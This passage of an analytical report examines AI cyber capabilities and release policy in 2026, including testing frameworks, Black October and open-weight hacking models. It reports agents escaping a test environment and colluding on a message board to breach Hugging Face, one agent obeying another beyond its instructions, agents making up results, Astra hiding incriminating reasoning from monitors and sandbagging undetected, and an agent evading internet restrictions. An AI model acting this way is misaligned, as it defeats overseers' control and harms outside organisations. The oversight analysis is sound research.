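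Baloo would ask whether the total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage to attackers. She compares this with the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which US agencies weigh whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for their own use. Her question is consequentialist, and it does not automatically favour release, since the agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret. She believes that momentum currently favours attackers but that defenders should gain more in the end. Project Glasswing rests on much the same expectation. Her employer has a commercial interest in access to capable models.

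Three kinds of evidence could help decide between Baloo's two arguments. The most obvious is the number of breaches, but a modest change in that number would be hard to detect. Suppose there are 100 known serious breaches in an average month and a new model raises the number by 10%. Chance alone would move the monthly count by up to about 20 in either direction, so investigators would need roughly eight months of data from both before and after the release to have even a fair chance of noticing the change. By then developers would have released several newer models.

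Investigators could learn more from the attackers' backgrounds than from the number of breaches. If gating works as Baloo describes, wide access should lead to more advanced attacks by people with no record of skilled work, even if the total number of breaches barely changes.

The third kind of evidence is the speed of repairs. A developer with more qualified applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and compare how quickly the winners and losers fix known flaws. If the winners were much faster, Saxe and Baloo would have the measurement their case lacks, while no difference would mean that exclusion does defenders little harm. The 18-day shutdown was too short and too sudden to provide this evidence.

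### A voluntary framework and the charge of licensing

The government used its influence again before its framework was ready. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners and wrote that the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

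Officials completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The article, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had similarly argued in June that the order had led to compulsory approval in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements.

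A licensing system normally has a legal duty to apply, published conditions and a penalty for going ahead without permission. In August 2026 the United States had only the penalty. No law required a company to submit its model, and the order disclaimed any such requirement. But after what happened to Fable, a company that refused a request could expect an export order within days, on legal grounds that a court might take much longer to review. No company had tested this by refusing. OpenAI may have complied over GPT-5.6 because it feared such an order, or because it saw some merit in the request.

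Supporters of both framings have reason to dislike this arrangement. To a consequentialist, an unpredictable delay does more harm than a predictable one, because customers and developers can't plan around it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. To a supporter of precaution, a secret standard gives developers little guidance about what to make safe. Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and came after the release.

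The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism. A president could give one political party's committee early access to a new model, or hold back one company's product while approving a competitor's, and the public might never find out. The Center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model but to require disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. Officials could still act quickly, but they would have to justify a suspension after ordering it and could not keep a model off the market indefinitely on evidence that nobody else had seen.

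### Testing closed models while exempting open ones

The framework reportedly has one large exemption, for open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework, who said it would not apply to these models and would focus on the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The text is secret, so outsiders cannot check this or see the official reason for the exemption.

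The exemption is hard to justify under the precautionary framing. Anthropic withdrew Fable within hours, strengthened its safeguards, and put it back. Nobody could have done this with a model that people had already downloaded. If the government may examine only some models before release, a precautionary policy would start with the ones nobody can recall.

A capability threshold would already leave out weaker models, whether open or closed, so a separate exemption for open weights makes a difference only once an open model crosses the threshold. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best American products, but that gap does not justify exempting open models capable enough to cross the threshold.

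Consequentialists have better arguments for exempting open models from testing. The administration's own 2025 AI plan claimed benefits for open models, and a month's wait could be harder on a small developer than on OpenAI. American testing could also push users towards Chinese models that were never tested this way. These benefits are real and might justify faster or cheaper tests for open models, but they don't show that testing those models is less valuable.

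A hypothetical example suggests that testing before release is worth more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 10,000, which is an expected loss of 100, and a perfect test would reveal the danger. If the developer hosts the model, it might notice the misuse and switch the model off in time to avoid 80% of the loss. That leaves an expected loss of 20 for the test to prevent. With open weights, nobody can switch the model off, so the test prevents the full expected loss of 100. Testing the open model is therefore worth five times as much. A consequentialist would exempt the open model from testing only if the test also cost far more or if the government could do nothing useful with the result.

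The government's weak legal position may explain the exemption better than either framing does. US export rules contain an exception for software that is already widely available, so an order like the one against Fable would be hard to use once a developer had published its model's weights. Foreign developers can also ignore an American request. But the framework is supposed to be voluntary, so officials don't need legal power to ask an American developer for 30 days with an open model before it publishes the weights. The exemption also gives a company that dislikes the tests a reason to publish its weights.

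## July to October 2026: GPT-6 Astra, laboratory incidents and calls to slow down

In July 2026, a model that OpenAI had never meant to release broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets for much of the AI industry. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, meaning programs in which a model takes many actions on its own, and the agents got out of their isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

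Neither framing applies easily to this case. Gated and staged releases limit who can use a model, but no outsider was using this one. Supporters of precaution want developers to measure a model's dangers before releasing it, but here the testing itself caused the harm. Comparing a release with its alternatives doesn't help either, because OpenAI was not deciding whether to release the model.

### The breach of Hugging Face

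Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had switched off the classifiers that protect its products and tested models that refused less than usual, to measure the most they could do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record expected questions about liability (*OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

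The agents were trying to pass a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those tasks made up less than a quarter of the test but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Agents that were supposed to work separately used the board to share discoveries and divide up the work. Breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores, and most already had the answer they needed. They believed, wrongly, that the scoring also checked how they had found it.

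Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on the board and about 700 joined the attack. Some of the others refused because they judged the attack unethical. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, but continued when another agent told it to.

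Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that was, and they let the tests resume after repairs. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

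Some of the protections OpenAI already gave its customers might have prevented the breach. In later tests, the company found that its normal product settings could make a model over a hundred times less likely to attack the systems around it, and that its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI produced both figures itself, and it tested the monitoring system as it stood in August, after the company had studied the incident. Monitoring is still easy to defend in either framing, because a company can monitor a model without stopping it from showing what it can do.

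OpenAI took the research model out of use, isolated its test environments more strictly, and extended monitoring to all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. When a serious alert arrives, staff must now pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a small precautionary rule, since an unclear alert stops the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

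### Why Hugging Face used an open model

The breach soon became an argument for open weights. Philip Rathle, the chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, said that Hugging Face had defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable closed ones, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

Hugging Face gives a different account, in which it had access to leading closed models and tried them first. To investigate, its staff had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) also attributes the switch to safeguards.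 Using AI, the staff worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

The corrected version still supports the case for wide access. Baloo and Saxe had argued that safeguards against attackers also hamper defenders. In this case the safeguards hampered defenders during a real attack, while the attacking models ran with reduced refusals. The defenders were able to use an open model, which no provider could block.

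But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A provider that had already verified the company could have let its requests through. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after the breach, and such programmes work in an emergency only if defenders have already joined. Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack. Delangue called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

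### Other companies, and the danger of testing

Like OpenAI, Anthropic lost control of tests. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured evaluations dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic later halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. Meta and Google also disclosed incidents.

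According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had by then documented 44 cases in which the leading companies' agents did something their users had not wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. The cases range from cheating on a task to attacking a company, and the count depends on what developers notice and disclose, so it doesn't measure how often they occur. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and study their training data.

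The earlier worked example gave "never release" a value of zero. That now looks too high, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. If that risk is the same whatever the developer decides afterwards, it lowers the value of every option equally and can't help choose between them, but it does affect whether to train and test such a model at all, and how quickly.

Testing may still be worth the danger. With a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, waiting for a perfect test was worth 89.55 in that example, compared with 50 for releasing at once. Testing would be worse than releasing at once only if the test itself had more than about a 0.4% chance of causing the same catastrophe.

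### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI was preparing another model, Astra, which had no part in the breach. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking, the highest in its safety policy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger of that kind, and Critical if it creates a new kind with no ready precedent. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

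- find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal

Once a model reached Critical, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is stricter than the rule for the High level, which requires safeguards against misuse before release. But OpenAI writes the standard and judges whether it has met it. The 2025 policy also said that OpenAI expected to update the document before any model became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra by the 2025 definition.

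OpenAI acted on the unclear result, as it had with ChatGPT agent a year earlier. It paused work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls, while work that met them continued. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being scored on its attempts, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

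On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's experts had told Astra to attack a widely used browser, without suggesting how. After 29 hours it broke into a version that lacked some of the normal protections, and it needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. It also took over a well-defended operating system within 12 hours. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 harder challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The rating was probably cautious, because two successes in OpenAI's own laboratory are weak evidence that a model can defeat "many" such systems.

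### The case for releasing it

Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra, on the grounds that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, including requests for a demonstration exploit. OpenAI initially gave the fuller hacking abilities only to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

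OpenAI had to guard against misuse by customers and against harmful actions by the model itself. On misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak attempts, up from 59% for Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of getting through at least once. The real figure should be much lower, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to be hard and tested the model without the classifiers and account monitoring that also protect the product.

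To test the model's own behaviour, OpenAI took the most difficult tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face breach and added security systems as tempting targets. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its system card that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

There were stronger reasons for doubt. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Astra is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose without being noticed, it succeeded. According to The Next Web, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off, had carried out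 an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The institute's test differed from OpenAI's, so both results can be accurate. Together they show how much a comparison of models' behaviour depends on the test.

OpenAI's justification doesn't fully fit either framing. The company accepted the burden of showing that Astra was safe enough, but it also set the standard and announced that the model had met it. A supporter of precaution would want someone else to judge the evidence. OpenAI also cited benefits, especially for defenders, but didn't estimate them or make the comparison with the remaining risk that a consequentialist would want.

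OpenAI's policy also allows it to relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to admit publicly that it was doing so, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in the announcement of 1 September.

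Later that month OpenAI stopped a release because of the model's own behaviour. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters' summary, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Limiting who could use GPT-6.1 Astra would not have removed this danger, which did not depend on a malicious user.

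### How fast to go

In August, OpenAI wrote that it was deliberately pacing its work. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries. He wrote that AI systems were starting to improve themselves across the industry. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Staff also wrote a letter on the subject, *Pacing the Frontier*.

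Three days after Amodei's essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. At the end of the month, President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI.

| Position | Stakes it counts | Stakes it leaves out |
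|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps | Loss of control, and safeguards falling behind capability | How much delayed benefit would be too much |
| Zuckerberg's company-by-company delays | Each developer's knowledge of its own model, and the cost of stopping companies that have no problem | Harm to outsiders from the least careful developer |
| Trump's refusal | Growth and America's lead over its rivals | Harm to American companies from American models |

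Amodei's steps need very different amounts of cooperation. A company can admit evaluators on its own and lose little, but one that slows down alone may lose its lead. That makes the promises about evaluators easier to believe than general support for pacing. An agreement among competitors to develop products more slowly could also break competition law unless governments approved it. A slowdown would benefit companies that are already ahead, which is a reason to have someone else set its terms.

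Zuckerberg's position has some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work after their own incidents without any agreement or order requiring it. But OpenAI paused its training only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If each company relies on its own judgment, the unilateralist's curse applies to risky tests as well as releases, because one overly optimistic developer can harm outsiders who had no say in the test.

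Trump's argument is strongest if slowing down would hand the lead to countries that take less care. It applies less well to the precautions that would have mattered in July. Monitoring a test and keeping it off the internet use some of OpenAI's computing power and staff time, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the race. He could reject a general slowdown and still require both precautions.

### From a voluntary accord to binding rules

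On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Unlike August's pre-release testing framework, the internal controls could apply to models that a company never intends to release, and the summer's harm began with such models. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

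The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce severe risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In July the EU postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

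These rules fit the Hugging Face case badly. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never planned to sell the model that led the attack. But OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and copied some private data into a public dataset, so the exemption could not cover the whole incident.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers models that developers use only internally. Large developers must publish their safety policies and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices align with this law and with the EU's code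 of practice for general-purpose models.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, though. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the breach of Hugging Face caused none of these. The breach might still count under a category for models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could lose control of hundreds of agents for a week and reasonably argue that it did not have to tell the state.

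Illinois has also adopted binding rules. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to register from November 2026 and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role one day after connecting its agents to the breach, within that limit. A reporting deadline would not have exposed the problem sooner, because OpenAI's security leaders had not understood the warnings from May. To catch such a failure earlier, a regulator would have to require monitoring during tests or put its own evaluators inside the company.

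## August to November 2026: open-weight models reach the withheld capability

At the end of August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which wrote exploits about as well as Mythos Preview in at least one test. Anyone with enough computing power could now run the model without a provider monitoring its use, and no reporting law can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The release is the closest thing to a test of the warnings people gave in April, although by then defenders had had almost five months to prepare.

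### What people predicted

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) collected what prominent people had said about Mythos Preview. The table also includes a later warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Such abilities would soon spread, perhaps beyond developers committed to using them safely, and the effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" |
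| 9 April | Zvi Mowshowitz | Mythos would give attackers zero-days for "essentially all the software on Earth", and "it would be chaos" |
| 10 April | Rob Wiblin | If criminals or hostile states got Mythos, "it would be an actual disaster" |
| 22 June | Five Eyes agencies | AI models that dramatically accelerate cyber threats were only months away |

Only the Five Eyes agencies gave a date, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported. The others described what would happen if attackers had the capability. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep these abilities from malicious people.

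None of the four quantified the harm, but Ryan Greenblatt estimated soon after Anthropic's announcement that publishing the weights of Mythos would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with a substantial chance of about a trillion.

"Severe" and "disaster" can describe very different outcomes. In a severe disruption, break-ins multiply, companies rush out emergency repairs and some services go offline for days, but most things keep working. In a disaster, hospitals, power grids or payment systems fail on a scale that no cyberattack has caused. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 attack that was plausibly the costliest ever, at roughly $10 billion. Greenblatt's figure is far above that, so he was predicting a disaster. Anthropic's wording fits either outcome, which makes it harder to prove wrong.

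### How close GLM-5.3 is to Mythos Preview

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training its previous model, GLM-5.2, on coding and agent work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai did not train a new model from scratch, so another developer with a strong open model could try the same method.

Anthropic ran the most direct comparison, which *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported on 1 October. The test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can write working exploits for flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, chance alone could explain the gap, and the results would be consistent with GLM-5.3's true success rate being anywhere from six percentage points below Mythos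 Preview's to three points above it.

Anthropic also tried GLM-5.3 on 100 tasks from a harder internal test, and it took full control of the target program in 4. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed at all of those. Anthropic's researchers found that they could weaken the model's refusals while it kept most of its normal abilities.

Anthropic sells closed models and has argued for restrictions, so it gains if people think a rival's open model is dangerous. The published government comparison is independent but less direct, because it covers GLM-5.2. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) pairs each open model with the closed model that scores about the same, and counts the months between their release dates. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, on 70 short single-skill tasks. In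 longer attacks on simulated company networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, using different tests from the other government's.

AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates open models, because it didn't adjust its set-up to get the most out of them. It also cautioned against using the gap to predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM-5.3 apparently repeated that jump on exploit writing in less than five months, which is within AISI's range. Anthropic had said in June that it expected many other companies to have models of this class in 6 to 12 months, and Z.ai matched the class on this one skill in less than three.

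GLM-5.3 may be weaker than Mythos Preview at long attacks. Mythos Preview had sometimes completed AISI's 32-step network attack, while GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. If GLM-5.3 had the same weakness, it would match Mythos Preview at writing exploits but still need a person, or better software around it, to use them inside a network.

### Black October

Seven weeks after Z.ai published the weights, a run of security emergencies led people online to call the month "Black October". The largest involved two flaws in the programming language PHP that could let a remote attacker take control of a web server. PHP is used by about 70% of the websites whose server language is known.

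Sundararajan's *Black October* explains that researchers had raised the possibility of such an attack in 2004 but could not produce a working one. In 2026 two companies did so using AI. Calif used OpenAI's leading models, as part of an OpenAI programme for repairing shared software, and Google's security company Wiz used in-house models. Both told the PHP Foundation privately, as coordinated disclosure requires, but someone leaked details well before a patch was ready.

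The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of users trying to exploit the flaws ten hours before the official announcement, and the number of attempts later reached the millions, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking*. Volunteers did much of the repair work, and the first patch did not cover older versions of PHP. The National Security Agency told website owners to install the patch at once or take their sites offline, and several governments took theirs down.

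Open-weight models did not cause this severe disruption. Defenders used models that OpenAI and Google controlled to find the flaws, and attackers learned of the flaws from a leak. The episode is evidence that a patch gap is dangerous regardless of who finds the flaw.

Within days, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*, Microsoft issued its largest software update ever, fixing more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Anthropic's Claude. Also within days, Google's threat researchers reported that the number of flaws disclosed each month had doubled during the year because of AI. But Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that a newly disclosed flaw is not an attack, and the count may be rising only because more people are looking.

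Counts of break-ins are better evidence of harm. Reuters asked 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October, and most reported large increases, often between 30% and 100%. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* gives figures for several of the firms.

| Firm | Incidents in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Tripled | October 2025 |
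| Cisco | More than doubled | Its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, with severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | Flat | October 2025 |

Increases this large at so many firms are not ordinary monthly variation, but the size of the underlying change is less certain. The firms sell help with break-ins, so they have a commercial interest in reporting increases. They also compare October with different periods, and alarming news prompts customers to check their systems and call. Some counts may instead be too low, because fully booked firms can't take more cases. On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Sophos handled no more incidents than a year earlier but billed 23% more hours.

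Some of October's increase would probably have happened without GLM-5.3. Rapid7's vice-president Christiaan Beek saw "a year-long climb in volume", mostly of lower-level intrusions. Attackers were also getting faster before GLM-5.3 existed. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks on publicly disclosed flaws that the security company CrowdStrike observed came within 48 hours of disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* reports CrowdStrike's view that attackers reached this speed before leading AI models had much effect on the search for flaws.

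The survey counts incidents, not money lost. Wilson's *What happened in Black October?* reports that the largest loss was the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which many people blame on a North Korean group. That theft alone is weak evidence about AI. Lambert notes that thieves have robbed cryptocurrency companies for years, which makes such thefts a poor guide to new dangers. Wilson concludes that the amount of damage hackers can do had not grown radically, but that unskilled hackers could now do serious damage.

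### An espionage campaign run on DeepSeek

The clearest record of attackers using a Chinese model comes from CrowdStrike. On 17 October, a group linked to China that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX, a free program that turns a language model into a team of hacking agents. Over 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

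A person chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions. A main agent divided the work among other agents, which kept their findings in a shared record and tried another approach when one failed. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work against such groups, said that someone typing commands by hand typically manages up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations. It also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*. The larger figure includes cases where the company had only moderate confidence that the attackers got in.

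The company counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. Some of the increase may be due to better detection, because investigators were also learning to recognise the traces that ARTEX leaves.

This campaign weakens the argument that attackers were waiting for a model as good as Mythos. Help Net Security describes the agents' techniques as familiar. In one case the agents used security keys from 2022 that a Greek government body had apparently never replaced. In AISI's simulated company network, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released earlier in 2026, had done worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best. But AISI estimated that a long run through the network cost only $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6.

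The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 had seen the same preference in August. Its researchers said in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that state-linked Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. The hackers liked DeepSeek because it was cheap and rarely refused requests. TeamT5 had seen no attack using the more capable Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive to run.

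Models were useful to these attackers mainly for doing ordinary work quickly on many targets at once. A capability threshold based on finding zero-days would not have covered this use. Withholding GLM-5.3 would not have stopped it either, since the model they mostly used came from another developer. Vapor Panda may not have needed open weights, because a group can also pay to use DeepSeek on the company's servers. If Vapor Panda did that, the company could have watched for the attacks and closed the accounts.

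### Epoch AI's patch gap study

Epoch AI tested whether an open model could build attacks on newly fixed browser flaws before the fixes reached users. Browser makers publish code changes before they release the update, which gives attackers time to study the changes.

Epoch gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since its release. The model had to identify the security fixes, pick flaws it could exploit and build an attack that would read a file on a user's computer when the user visited a web page. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian-language account of the study, the model succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000.

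The same approach failed against Chrome, even after Epoch spent around $100,000. ExploitBench covers only one component of Chrome, which may explain why GLM-5.3 could do well on the benchmark but still fail against the whole browser.

In all six successes, GLM-5.3 rediscovered the same unpublished flaw, or zero-day, and used it to escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer. The successes are therefore not six separate pieces of evidence. Mozilla fixed the flaw in the version of 27 October after a warning from Epoch. The study shows that GLM-5.3 could use the patch gap when it also had a zero-day, and that it could find one by itself. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed now that this flaw is fixed.

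Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* adds that Epoch worked in a specially prepared environment, so not every user of the model could repeat the result. A criminal would also have to get people to visit the page, avoid detection and make use of whatever the files contained.

Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but an open model could still find another a few months later. Either Mozilla missed it, or programmers had added it since. Evidently, a head start does not rid a large, changing program of all serious flaws.

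The study does support shortening the time between publishing a repair and delivering it to users, as Epoch recommends. If a repair were public for seven days before users received it, an attacker who needed two days to build an attack would have five days to use it. If Mozilla cut the delay to three days, the attacker would have one. Epoch also advises developers not to publish several repairs at once when an attacker could combine the flaws. Both measures protect users whether the attacker has an open model, a stolen one or none.

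Lambert guessed in April that running a model of Mythos's size would cost some $10,000 a day. By autumn, the cost barrier was much lower, at about $1,000 per attack by Epoch's figures.

### From one flaw to mass damage

John Halstead and Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examine how AI models that are better at hacking could lead to a catastrophe. They focus on a worm that spreads between machines by itself and destroys or encrypts data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. Both used exploits that the National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April of that year. The attacks came within two months of the leak.

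Halstead and Righetti treat this as an accidental experiment. Once attackers had the exploits, they managed the rest, so the exploits were the main obstacle. They call them "elite exploits", which have to meet three conditions:

- They spread without any action by a user.
- They let an attacker run programs on a distant machine with high privileges.
- They work against widely used software.

The Firefox attack does not meet the first condition, because someone has to visit a web page. The PHP flaws came closer, because an attacker could take control of a server remotely without tricking anyone.

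| Step towards a destructive worm | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Find a serious flaw in common software | Open and closed models had both done so |
| Write a working exploit | GLM-5.3 did so for Firefox |
| Make it an elite exploit | No public test shows that GLM-5.3 can do this |
| Build a worm that carries it and damages data | Experts think this is much easier than writing the exploit |
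| Decide to release it | Individual hackers often did from 1998 to 2005, and states have done so more recently |
| Reach many machines before their owners patch | Depends on the software and how quickly people act |

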